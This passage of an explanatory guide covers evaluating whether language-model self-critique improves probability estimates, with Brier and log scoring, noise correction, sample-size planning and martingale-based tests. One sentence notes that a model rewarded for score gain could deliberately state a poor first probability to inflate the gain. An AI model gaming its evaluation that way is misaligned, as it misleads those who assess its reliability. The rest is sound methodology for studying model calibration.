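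The study cannot show which format is more accurate, because the people who wrote the new sentences recorded only which way each should push the probability. A smaller shift might therefore be an improvement. To find out, the tester can try both formats on a small set of resolved claims and use the one with the better Brier scores in the main test. Without such a trial, a single estimate is the safer choice for small models. Five estimates are worth considering for a larger model that often answers 0% or 100%.

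Jhang also varied how the prompt introduced the new sentence. Some prompts began "Here is something else you learned", and others "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the average shift in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. It also made changes in the wrong direction more common in all seven configurations in the table. An extreme case involved two college football players in a game. When the prompt presented it as a fact that the players were all ten years old, one Gemma model lowered its probability for the hypothesis from 80% to 0%. When the prompt attributed the same claim to "someone", the probability rose to 100%, perhaps because the model discounted the claim as absurd.

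A critique also needs an introduction, and "Here is your review of the reasoning" could influence the model more than "Here are some comments". Real and placebo critiques should have the same introduction, or the test will partly measure the effect of its wording.

### Measuring the noise

Jhang repeated the questions for 20 pairs to measure how much a model's estimate varies between identical calls. The average difference between the two single estimates was 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

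This noise inflates movement (M), the average squared change from p0 to p1. Suppose the true change is d, and the two readings contain independent random errors e0 and e1 that average zero. The recorded change is then d + e1 − e0. When we square this and take the average, the cross terms vanish and leave:

expected squared change = d² + variance of e0 + variance of e1

If the errors in p0 and p1 each have a standard deviation of 0.05, each variance is 0.0025, and noise adds 0.005 to M. A model that never revises its probabilities would appear to revise them as much as one that changes every probability by 7 percentage points. Averaging ten independent readings of each probability divides each variance by ten, so noise adds only 0.0005 to M.

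The tester can also estimate the noise and subtract it. For a single reading, the steps are:

1. Ask for p0 twice on the same input, and work out the average squared difference between the two readings over all claims.
2. Do the same for p1.
3. Take the mean of the two results and subtract it from M.

Averaging also improves accuracy. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. The difference is exactly the variance of the forecasts. For example, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 for a true claim score 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09.

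In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs improved GPT-5.1's Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142 without any critique. A tester who compared a single p0 with an average of ten p1 readings could mistake such a gain for the effect of self-critique, so both probabilities need the same number of readings. Five readings of each may be enough when calls are expensive. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, found a sharp improvement from one forecast to five and a modest further improvement up to fifteen. It also found that results from single forecasts varied widely, even across 1,610 questions.

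All readings of p1 should follow the same critique. With different critiques, one might rightly raise the probability and another lower it, and averaging the readings would cancel out real changes as well as noise. To see how much the result depends on the particular critique, the tester can generate several critiques for each claim, calculate the squared change for each critique, and average the squared changes.

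Averaging does not remove errors that all the readings share. If a model is overconfident every time, the average will be overconfident too.

### A prompt sequence

The sequence below combines these choices for a stated probability. Each step uses a new call with no memory of the others, so the tester has to paste in any text that the step requires.

1. **Reasoning.** Give the model the claim and ask: "Set out the main reasons to think this claim is true and the main reasons to think it is false. Do not give a probability." If the test concerns the model's answer to a question, get the answer first and write the claim around it.
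2. **First probability.** Give the claim and the reasoning, and ask: "What is the probability that the claim is true? Reply with one number from 0 to 100. Decimals are allowed." Repeat this in ten separate calls. The average is p0.
3. **Critique.** Give the claim and the reasoning, without any of the numbers, and ask: "Check this reasoning for faults. For each one, explain whether it makes the claim look more likely or less likely than it should. If you find no faults, say so. Do not give a probability."
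4. **Clean-up.** Delete any probability for the claim from the reasoning and the critique. The reasoning needs this check before step 2, so that every later call uses the same text.
5. **Revised probability.** Give the claim, the reasoning and the critique, introduced as "Here is a review of the reasoning". Ask the question from step 2 in exactly the same words, again in ten separate calls. The average is p1.

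The critique prompt allows the model to find no faults and does not specify whether to raise or lower the probability. Each claim takes 22 calls: one for the reasoning, one for the critique and ten for each of the two probabilities.

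## Scoring the revision against what turned out true

The score gain, G, is the average drop in Brier score from p0 to p1. It depends on whether the revisions had the right direction and size, and simple algebra separates the two. A model can also improve its score by lowering every probability by the same amount, so testing whether its critiques distinguish true claims from false ones requires a further comparison.

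### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a model's actual probability for a claim is q, and it reports p. If the claim is true, which the model expects with probability q, the score is (1 − p)². If the claim is false, the score is p². The expected score is therefore:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Both sides multiply out to q − 2pq + p². The first term on the right does not depend on what the model reports. The second is zero if the model reports q and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the best expected score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same split.

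*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the search for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" to Brier in 1950. McCarthy stated the general principle clearly in 1956.

A simpler measure is the error rate, the share of claims for which the probability was on the wrong side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out that honesty never makes this rate worse in expectation, but that many dishonest reports do just as well. The error rate also doesn't change under most revisions. If a critique lowers the probability of a false claim from 0.95 to 0.55, the error rate stays the same, while the Brier score improves from 0.90 to 0.30.

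The proof covers one probability at a time. A model rewarded for the gain could increase its reward by deliberately giving a bad first probability. A later section discusses this training problem.

### When to use the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log loss, for a stated probability p is −ln(p) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false, so lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is lowest when p equals q, the probability that the claim is true. The expected score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it.

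The two scores differ most for probabilities near 0% and 100%. If a claim turns out true, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is only slightly worse. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is better for claims about rare events when it matters whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

Whether a revision makes the score worse can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a model gives each claim in a group a 5% probability, lowers them all to 1% after critique, and 3% of the claims turn out true. The Brier score is 0.0295 before and after, because 5% and 1% are equally far from 3%. The logarithmic score gets worse, from 0.140 to 0.148. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can disagree about imperfect forecasters no matter how much data there is.

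The logarithmic score also adds up neatly. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, for independent events, the total measures how probable the forecaster considered everything that actually happened. A forecaster who gives separate probabilities to two independent events gets the same total as one who multiplies them and gives a single probability to the pair. With several possible answers, the score depends only on the probability given to the answer that occurred. (For a yes-or-no claim this makes no difference, since one probability fixes the other.)

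The main drawback of the logarithmic score is that a model's average becomes infinite if it gives 0% to even one claim that turns out true. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this when comparing solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite average logarithmic score. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a zero probability for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin".

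Dai and Wang found that language models answer 0% or 100% often enough for this to matter. The record of what happened can also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search system decides how questions turned out. One such error, on a claim the model rightly gave 0%, would make the average infinite.

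For most before-and-after tests, the Brier score should therefore be the main measure, with the logarithmic score as a check. To keep the logarithmic score finite, the tester can decide before the test to treat anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. Reporting its actual probability still gives a model the best expected score, although 0% and 1% now get the same score.

The Brier score can mislead when a test mixes rare events with evenly balanced questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 5% chance of a yes and 50 with a 50% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the balanced questions scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves moderately on the balanced questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and looks better. Testers who use both kinds of question should report the gain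 for each separately.

### Direction and size

Write d for the change in probability, p1 − p0, and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. The gain on one claim is (y − p0)² − (y − p1)². Replacing p1 with p0 + d and multiplying out leaves 2d(y − p0) − d². Averaged over all the claims, with E standing for the average, this becomes:

G = 2E[d(y − p0)] − E[d²]

The last term is movement, M. The first term is positive if the probabilities tended to move towards the outcomes. In the *Saturday Night Live* example, the forecaster lowered the probability from 0.68 to 0.40, and the singer did not say the word, so d is −0.28 and y − p0 is −0.68. Twice their product is 0.38, and subtracting the squared change of 0.08 gives the gain of 0.30.

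Movement always reduces the gain, and only moving in the right direction can offset that reduction. If a model's revisions are unrelated to the errors in its first probabilities, the first term is zero on average and the score gets worse by M.

A model may also move in the right direction but too far. To check this, imagine multiplying every revision by the same number, k. The gain would be 2kE[d(y − p0)] − k²M. As k rises from zero, this climbs to a peak and then falls, and the peak is at:

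best step size = E[d(y − p0)] / M

Putting this back into the formula for the gain gives:

G = (2 × best step size − 1) × M

| Best step size | The revisions | Score gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Went the wrong way on average | A loss greater than M |
| 0 | Were unrelated to the first errors | A loss of M |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Went the right way, but more than twice as far as they should | A smaller loss |
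| 0.5 | Went exactly twice as far as they should | Zero |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Went somewhat too far | Positive, but less than M |
| 1 | Were the right size | M |
| Above 1 | Did not go far enough | More than M |

Critiques can therefore be useful even when the gain is zero. If the best step size is 0.5, a user who changes the original probabilities by half as much as the model did will get better probabilities. But the best step size is an average, and a model can overreact on some claims and underreact on others. If the model hardly changes its probabilities, M is close to zero and the ratio means little.

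Economists have a related test. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, show that if forecasts are optimal, the average squared revision is at most twice the average product of the revision and the outcome. An optimal forecaster's revisions are also uncorrelated with its first forecasts, so this bound means that the gain cannot be negative. Patton and Timmermann applied tests of this kind to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and inflation and found departures from optimality that conventional tests often missed.

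### When the gain equals the movement

If the revised probabilities are calibrated, the gain should equal the movement. Suppose that among claims with the same first probability p0 and the same revised probability p1, the fraction that are true is p1. The average of y in that group is then p1, so the average of d(y − p0) is d(p1 − p0) = d². Averaging over the groups gives E[d(y − p0)] = M, so the best step size is 1 and G = M.

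The calibration has to hold within each of these groups. Suppose a model starts with well-calibrated probabilities of 80% and 20%, in equal numbers, and after critique assigns 50% to every claim. Half of all the claims are true, so the revised probabilities are calibrated overall. But the Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.25, because the revised probabilities no longer distinguish likely claims from unlikely ones. The new figure of 50% is far too low for the claims that started at 80%.

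In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove a companion result that does not involve outcomes. A Bayesian's expected belief movement equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which is the Brier score a calibrated forecaster expects.

Random variation between a model's answers can make the best step size misleading. An error in p0 affects both d and y − p0, so it adds its variance to E[d(y − p0)]. As before, M increases by the error variances of both answers. A model that never really revises but gives slightly different numbers each time will therefore appear to have a best step size of 0.5.

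Noise can also make good revisions look excessive. Suppose a model revises by 10 percentage points each time, which is exactly right, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The measured best step size will be about 0.83 instead of 1. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes the same distortion, in which noise makes a rational agent appear to overreact. To correct the best step size, the tester removes the noise from M and subtracts the variance of the error in p0 from E[d(y − p0)]. The gain needs no correction if p0 and p1 are equally noisy, because the two effects cancel.

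### Three models with the same movement

Three invented models each revise their probabilities for 100 claims. Every revision is 20 percentage points, so M is 0.04 in all three cases.

In **Case 1**, the model gives each of 100 claims a probability of 60%, and 60 of them are true. After self-critique, it raises 50 of the claims to 80%, and 40 of those are true. It lowers the other 50 to 40%, and 20 of those are true.

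**Case 2.** The model starts from the same point and makes the same revisions, but they are unrelated to whether the claims are true. In each half, 30 of the 50 claims are true.

**Case 3.** The model gives every claim 90%, but only 70 are true. After critique it lowers all of them to 70%.

| | First Brier score | Revised Brier score | Score gain | Best step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |
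| Case 2 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1 |

The first two cases differ in score gain, but not in how often or how far the models revised their probabilities.

But Cases 1 and 3 have the same gain and the same best step size, although only the revisions in Case 1 reflect information about individual claims. The model in Case 3 made a blanket reduction, which a user could have made without any critique. The improvement is real but isn't evidence that the model found faults in particular pieces of reasoning.

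### Separating calibration from discrimination

Splitting the Brier score into parts shows the difference between these two cases. Take all the claims to which a model gives the same probability, p, and let a be the share of them that are true. Their average Brier score is:

a(1 − a) + (p − a)²

This is the formula from the proof of honesty, with the actual frequency in place of the model's actual probability. The first term measures how mixed the group is. It is zero if the claims are all true or all false, and highest if half are true. The second term measures calibration, and is zero if the stated probability matches the frequency. Averaged over every group, the two terms add up to the whole Brier score. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, call the first average the refinement score and the second the calibration score.

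They illustrate the split with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, separates the two kinds of day perfectly but gives probabilities too close to 50%. This forecaster's Brier score of 0.0625 comes entirely from poor calibration.

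Dimitriadis and colleagues break the score down further into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who gives every claim a probability equal to the overall share of true claims. Discrimination is how much sorting the claims into groups improves on that score.

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
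| Case 1, first | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Case 1, revised | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Case 2, first | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Case 2, revised | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Case 3, first | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Case 3, revised | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The whole gain comes from discrimination in Case 1 and from calibration in Case 3. This is consistent with the AUROC, which, with ties counted as half, rises from 0.50 to 0.71 in Case 1 and stays at 0.50 in the other two cases.

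A revision can improve calibration while making the forecasts worse. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful, and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). If a critique persuaded the second forecaster to adopt the first one's numbers, calibration would improve but the Brier score would get worse.

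The split is harder to calculate with real data because averaging ten readings produces many different probabilities. If no two claims share a probability, every group contains one claim, and the formula attributes the entire score to miscalibration. Testers usually group similar probabilities, but the result depends on where they draw the boundaries. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead fit the curve that best matches the outcomes, requiring only that it never falls as the stated probability rises.

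### Real models do both at once

Finlay and colleagues report two models' average confidence before and after reasoning, separately for right and wrong answers. The confidence before reasoning isn't a true p0, because the models had not yet answered, but the changes in confidence show both effects.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model was right 58% of the time. After reasoning, its average confidence fell from 0.890 to 0.648 when it was right, and from 0.888 to 0.504 when it was wrong. Its confidence then distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, which it had hardly done before, but it was also much lower overall.

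If the model had started at exactly 0.889 on every question, its initial Brier score would have been about 0.34, and lowering every probability to 0.58 would have reduced the score to 0.24. The model's actual score after revision was 0.205. By this rough estimate, a uniform reduction would have achieved about 70% of the improvement.

The smaller model came closer to Case 1 on mathematics problems. Its confidence rose from 0.785 to 0.835 when it was right and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 when it was wrong.

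### Recalibrating the first probabilities

To find out whether a critique did more than correct a general tendency to overconfidence, the tester can correct that tendency without any critique and compare the results:

1. Collect a separate set of claims of the same kind, with known outcomes, and obtain a p0 for each.
2. Work out how often claims with each p0 were true.
3. Use this to correct the first probabilities in the main test. If claims given 90% were true 70% of the time in the separate set, replace each 90% with 70%.
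4. Subtract the Brier score of p1 from the Brier score of the corrected first probabilities.

In Case 3, the corrected first probability is 70%, the same as the revised one, so no gain remains. In Case 1, the first probabilities were already calibrated, so the full gain of 0.04 remains.

This works for any revision that depends only on the first probability, p0, such as moving every forecast towards 50%. For each value of p0, the actual frequency of true claims gives the best Brier score, so with enough data no such rule can score better than the corrected probabilities. Any remaining improvement must come from information the revision adds about individual claims.

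With few claims at each value, it is better to fit a smooth curve than to use the raw frequencies. A common choice is:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = a + b × ln(p0 / (1 − p0))

Here r is the corrected probability, and the separate claims determine a and b. If b is below 1, the curve makes the probabilities less extreme. The tester first has to move answers of 0% and 100% slightly towards 50%, because the formula does not work at those values.

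The correction must be estimated on claims other than those being scored. Foster and Hart show that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on the same questions always lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration score, but this uses answers the model didn't have. They also give a method for forecasting as outcomes arrive one by one, which replaces each new forecast with the share of earlier events that happened after the same forecast. They prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecasts' calibration score, whatever the pattern of events.

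A useful critique can also fail this comparison if the model overreacts to it. Suppose the model in Case 1 sorts the claims equally well but moves twice as far, to 100% and 20%. Its revised Brier score is 0.24, so the gain is zero. If the tester also corrects the revised probabilities, again using separate claims, they return to 80% and 40%, and the gain of 0.04 reappears. Both comparisons are worth reporting. A user needs the one with p1 as stated to decide whether to rely on the model's revisions, and the one with p1 corrected shows whether the critique contained any information.

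The method works only if the separate claims resemble those in the main test. If a model is overconfident about elections but underconfident about sport, for example, a correction learned from one will distort its probabilities for the other.

### How many claims are needed

The gain varies widely from claim to claim, even when every revision is sensible. In Case 1, a claim that the model raised to 80% gains 0.12 if it is true and loses 0.28 if it is false. The average gain is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.18. With 100 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 0.005 to 0.075. The corresponding interval for the best step size is 0.56 to 1.44, which is too wide to show whether the model overreacts.

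Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test. For a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and has an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power), it becomes:

number of claims = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / G²

V is the variance of the gain on a single claim, and G is the average gain the tester hopes to detect. If the revised probabilities are calibrated and every revision has the same size, d, the average gain is d² and the variance is 4d² times the average of p1(1 − p1). In Case 1, the average of p1(1 − p1) is 0.20, so V is 0.032 and the formula gives 157 claims.

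The table shows the results for other sizes of revision, assuming the model starts at 60% and moves up for half the claims and down for the other half. The last column shows how many claims the test would need if the tester treated the first and revised scores as two unrelated sets.

| Size of each revision | Average gain | Claims needed | Claims needed without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 160 | 220 |
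| 10 points | 0.01 | 720 | 2,100 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,000 | 27,000 |

Halving the size of the revisions roughly quadruples the number of claims needed. By this standard, the 202 questions in Schneider and Schramm's study would be enough to reliably detect only revisions of about 18 points or more. The figures assume that the revisions are exactly the right size. If the model in Case 1 made the same revisions but the best step size were 0.75, the gain would be half as large and the test would need about 680 claims.

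Comparing a real critique with a placebo usually requires even more claims, because the placebo may produce part of the gain, leaving a smaller difference to detect.

The last column shows why the tester should use a paired test, calculating each claim's gain before analysing the gains. A hard claim tends to score badly both before and after the critique, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in error, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as the general practice.

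Taking more readings of each probability can't replace testing more claims, because it doesn't reduce the luck in how the claims turn out. Ten readings of p1 for the same claim all share one outcome, so the tester should average them and count the claim once. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the error look smaller than it is.

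The software also adjusts for the number of comparisons, because someone who tries ten critique prompts and reports only the best will often find a gain by chance.

### Claims that share an outcome

The formula for the number of claims assumes that the claims are independent, but forecasting questions often aren't. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who answers questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. If a critique leads the model to expect the eventual winner, dozens of its revisions may look good even though it was right about only one thing.

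Clustered standard errors allow for this. The tester groups related claims and calculates how far each claim's gain is from the average gain. The tester then adds up these differences within each group, squares each total, and sums the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by the number of claims gives the standard error. If the gains in a group tend to rise and fall together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. In one real evaluation, where many questions concerned the same passage of text, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one, which made the test only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

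For planning, if all the groups have the same size, the tester can multiply the required number of claims by:

1 + (claims per group − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the gains of two claims in the same group. With groups of eight and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier is 3.1, which raises the number of claims from 157 to about 490.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. The researchers chose the sample size as if all the results were independent. The multiplier turned out to be between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the measure, so their power calculation no longer applied. At 12.4, the 13 repeats of a task provide little more information than a single run.

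No scoring formula can fix a test whose results depend entirely on a single event, such as an election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The model's forecast dates must change too, so that the election is still unknown in only one of the periods.

Testing more models on the same claims also adds less information than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If score gains were as correlated as these errors, testing three models on 100 claims would give about as much information as testing one model on 118.

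## Judging revision when no outcome is known

Some claims take years to resolve, and others, such as the claim that a tax is unfair, never do. A tester can't calculate a score gain for these claims. Two tests avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities with each other instead of with the truth. Both rely on the martingale property, which implies that nobody should be able to predict the average revision from the first probability alone.

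### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues check for such predictability with a regression. The tester takes the revision of each claim, p1 − p0, and fits a straight line through the results:

p1 − p0 = a + b × p0 + error

The slope, b, is the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance of the revisions with the first probabilities, divided by the variance of the first probabilities. Under the martingale property, the average revision is zero at every value of p0, so the slope is zero.

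A positive slope usually means that high probabilities rise and low ones fall. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to revise in favour of one's existing view whatever the evidence. Suppose a model gives four claims 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and after critique gives them 15%, 38%, 62% and 85%. The average revision is zero, so a tester who checked only the average would miss the entrenchment. But the slope is 0.17, so a claim that starts 10 points higher gets, on average, a revision 1.7 points higher.

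The slope can also miss a pattern that the average would show. If a model lowers every probability by ten points, the slope is zero because the constant a accounts for the whole change. The slope and the average are therefore both worth reporting.

### Entrenchment in six models

He et al. tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) on three kinds of question. The first kind were forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second kind came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In the third kind, the model acted as a conference official deciding whether to accept a research paper, based on its abstract and reviews.

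The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated with a copy of themselves. Some runs had a "critical thinking" prompt, which told the model to consider that it might be wrong. Others had a "prior-conforming" prompt, which told it to argue only for its existing belief. The rest had neither prompt.

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect could build up over a long text. The three negative scores all came from paper review with the prior-conforming prompt, which is odd because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. Debate gave different results in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

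Asking for critical thinking barely changed the overall mean, which was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the prior-conforming prompt. These means seem to be averages of absolute values. With the minus signs kept, the paper's detailed results average 0.066, 0.070 and 0.064 in the same order, so the prior-conforming prompt has the lowest mean rather than the highest.

The critical-thinking prompt lowered the average score in forecasting. With chain of thought, the average was 0.031 without either prompt, 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt, and 0.062 with the prior-conforming prompt. However, nearly all of the improvement came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The score rose for three of the six models.

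Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse accuracy. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. In forecasting with chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. The link also appeared in regressions that controlled for factors such as the prompt and the model. These controls matter because a prompt that forbids counterarguments could cause both entrenchment and bad forecasts. He and colleagues could not show the link for paper review alone, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.

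Even when reasoning was entrenched, the revisions moved slightly closer to the truth on average, except under the prior-conforming prompt. Reasoning can therefore make a model's estimates more accurate even if it is biased towards the model's first view.

The main weakness of the study is that the models never stated their own probabilities. GPT-4o read their reasoning as an "independent third-party observer" and gave its own probability before the first step and after each step. The first probability was therefore GPT-4o's opinion of the question, and the later ones recorded how far the text had persuaded it. Two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 on about 20 problems each. But this only shows that other readers react to the text in a similar way, and the model that wrote it might have given different probabilities.

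The judge also received all the steps at once, which could produce a positive slope by itself. Suppose an unbiased argument starts at 60% and ends at either 80% or 40%. A judge that has already read the ending might rate the start at 62% in the first case and 58% in the second. The higher starting rating would precede the rise, making the reasoning look entrenched. A before-and-after test avoids this problem if the model states p0 in a separate call that doesn't include the critique.

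### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin measure how far a person's probabilities move and compare that with how much more certain the person becomes. They calculate uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. Someone who keeps making large revisions without becoming more certain is probably not responding to evidence correctly.

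For one revision, movement is (p1 − p0)², and the reduction in uncertainty is p0(1 − p0) − p1(1 − p1). Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying gives:

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p0 − 1)(p0 − p1)

For any given p0, the first bracket is fixed. The martingale property makes the second bracket zero on average, so the product is also zero on average. Expected movement therefore equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever information the reasoner receives.

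Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. At the start, the probability of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.1875. After the first toss, the probability is either 50% or 0%, so the movement is 0.0625 in both cases. Heads raises the uncertainty to 0.25 and tails lowers it to zero. The average uncertainty therefore falls by 0.0625, to 0.125.

The formula shows that the test can detect drift towards or away from 50%. Movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty when probabilities drift towards 50%, and is smaller than the reduction when they drift away. With only one revision per claim, the test is therefore closely related to the Martingale Score with its sign reversed. In the example with four claims, the average movement is only 0.001, while uncertainty falls by 0.018.

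The comparison is more useful when a model criticises itself several times, because movement then adds up the squared changes from every round. A model that alternates between 40% and 60% for ten rounds accumulates movement of 0.40, while its uncertainty stays at 0.24. A Bayesian starting at 40% would expect total movement of at most 0.24, even if it eventually learned the truth.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters, recruited mainly through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. Between 2011 and 2014, they made almost 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters showed some excess. (The researchers added the known outcome to the end of each series. Without it, the excess was 32%.)

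The excess movement seems to be a lasting habit, because forecasters with a lot of it in the first half of a year tended to have a lot in the second. Random error could explain it only if forecasts near 50% were typically off by about 13 points, which the researchers considered implausible. But the test doesn't show which habit it is, because in their model of biased reasoning, overreacting to new information and giving too little weight to one's earlier probability can both cause excess movement.

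### Poor revisions that pass

A model that never changes its probabilities passes both tests perfectly, even if its self-critique is only for show. Its revisions are all zero, so the slope, movement and uncertainty reduction are also zero.

Other tests that need no outcomes have similar gaps. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities about share prices and calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. No such profit exists if the probabilities are consistent with each other. They note that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent, even if the prediction was wrong. But the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

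Revisions unrelated to the truth can also pass the test. In the previous section, the models in Cases 1 and 2 made identical revisions, but only the first model's Brier score improved. Movement equals uncertainty reduction in both cases, so both models pass, and no test could tell them apart without the outcomes.

The movement test also misses every error that starts from 50%, where the bracket 2p0 − 1 is zero. A model could go from 50% to 75% after every critique and still pass.

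Opposite errors can cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, so an average over both kinds could show little error. Augenblick and Rabin found that betting market prices overreacted early and underreacted later, but movement and uncertainty reduction nearly balanced overall. To look for such errors, a tester can analyse critiques that report serious faults separately from those that report minor ones.

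### Good revisions that fail

A model that rightly corrects its overconfidence fails both tests. Suppose it gives half of its claims a probability of 90% and the rest 10%, but only 70% of the first half and 30% of the second are true. After critique, it changes these probabilities to 70% and 30%. The Martingale Score is −0.5, and movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.16. Both results suggest strong overreaction, yet the new probabilities are calibrated and the Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0.21.

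Conversely, a model whose first probabilities are too close to 50% should move them away from 50%, and it will then look entrenched. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts about simulated worlds, points out that a revision after new information can improve the score even when it poorly matches the size of the change the information justifies, because it may correct an error in the first forecast.

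### Noise in the first probability

Random variation in a model's answers makes a good reasoner look as if it overreacts. If the recorded p0 is too high by chance, p1 doesn't share the error, so the revision looks like a fall from a high first probability. If p0 is too low, the revision looks like a rise from a low one, and both errors push the slope down.

Let v be the variance of the error in p0, and V the variance of the true first probabilities. For a reasoner who satisfies the martingale property, the measured slope will be about:

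−v / (V + v)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the slope is −0.06. This is large enough to hide the amount of entrenchment that He and colleagues typically found. But this noise can't explain their positive scores, because it lowers the slope.

The same noise adds 2v to the excess movement. Errors in p1 don't bias either result as long as they are independent of p0, but they make both less precise.

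*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* corrects for this bias. In this study, five models chose chemistry and biology experiments in several rounds, and a judge model estimated their probabilities from their reasoning. The researchers replaced the usual slope with a ratio of two covariances. The numerator is the covariance between each revision and the probability from one round earlier, and the denominator is the covariance between the current probability and that earlier one. The bias disappears because the error in the earlier probability is unrelated to the error in the revision.

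When the method was tested on a simulated rational agent with noisy probabilities, the ordinary slope was −0.035, which wrongly suggested overreaction, and the corrected slope was 0.002. Subtracting the estimated noise from movement reduced the apparent excess from 0.024 to about −0.001.

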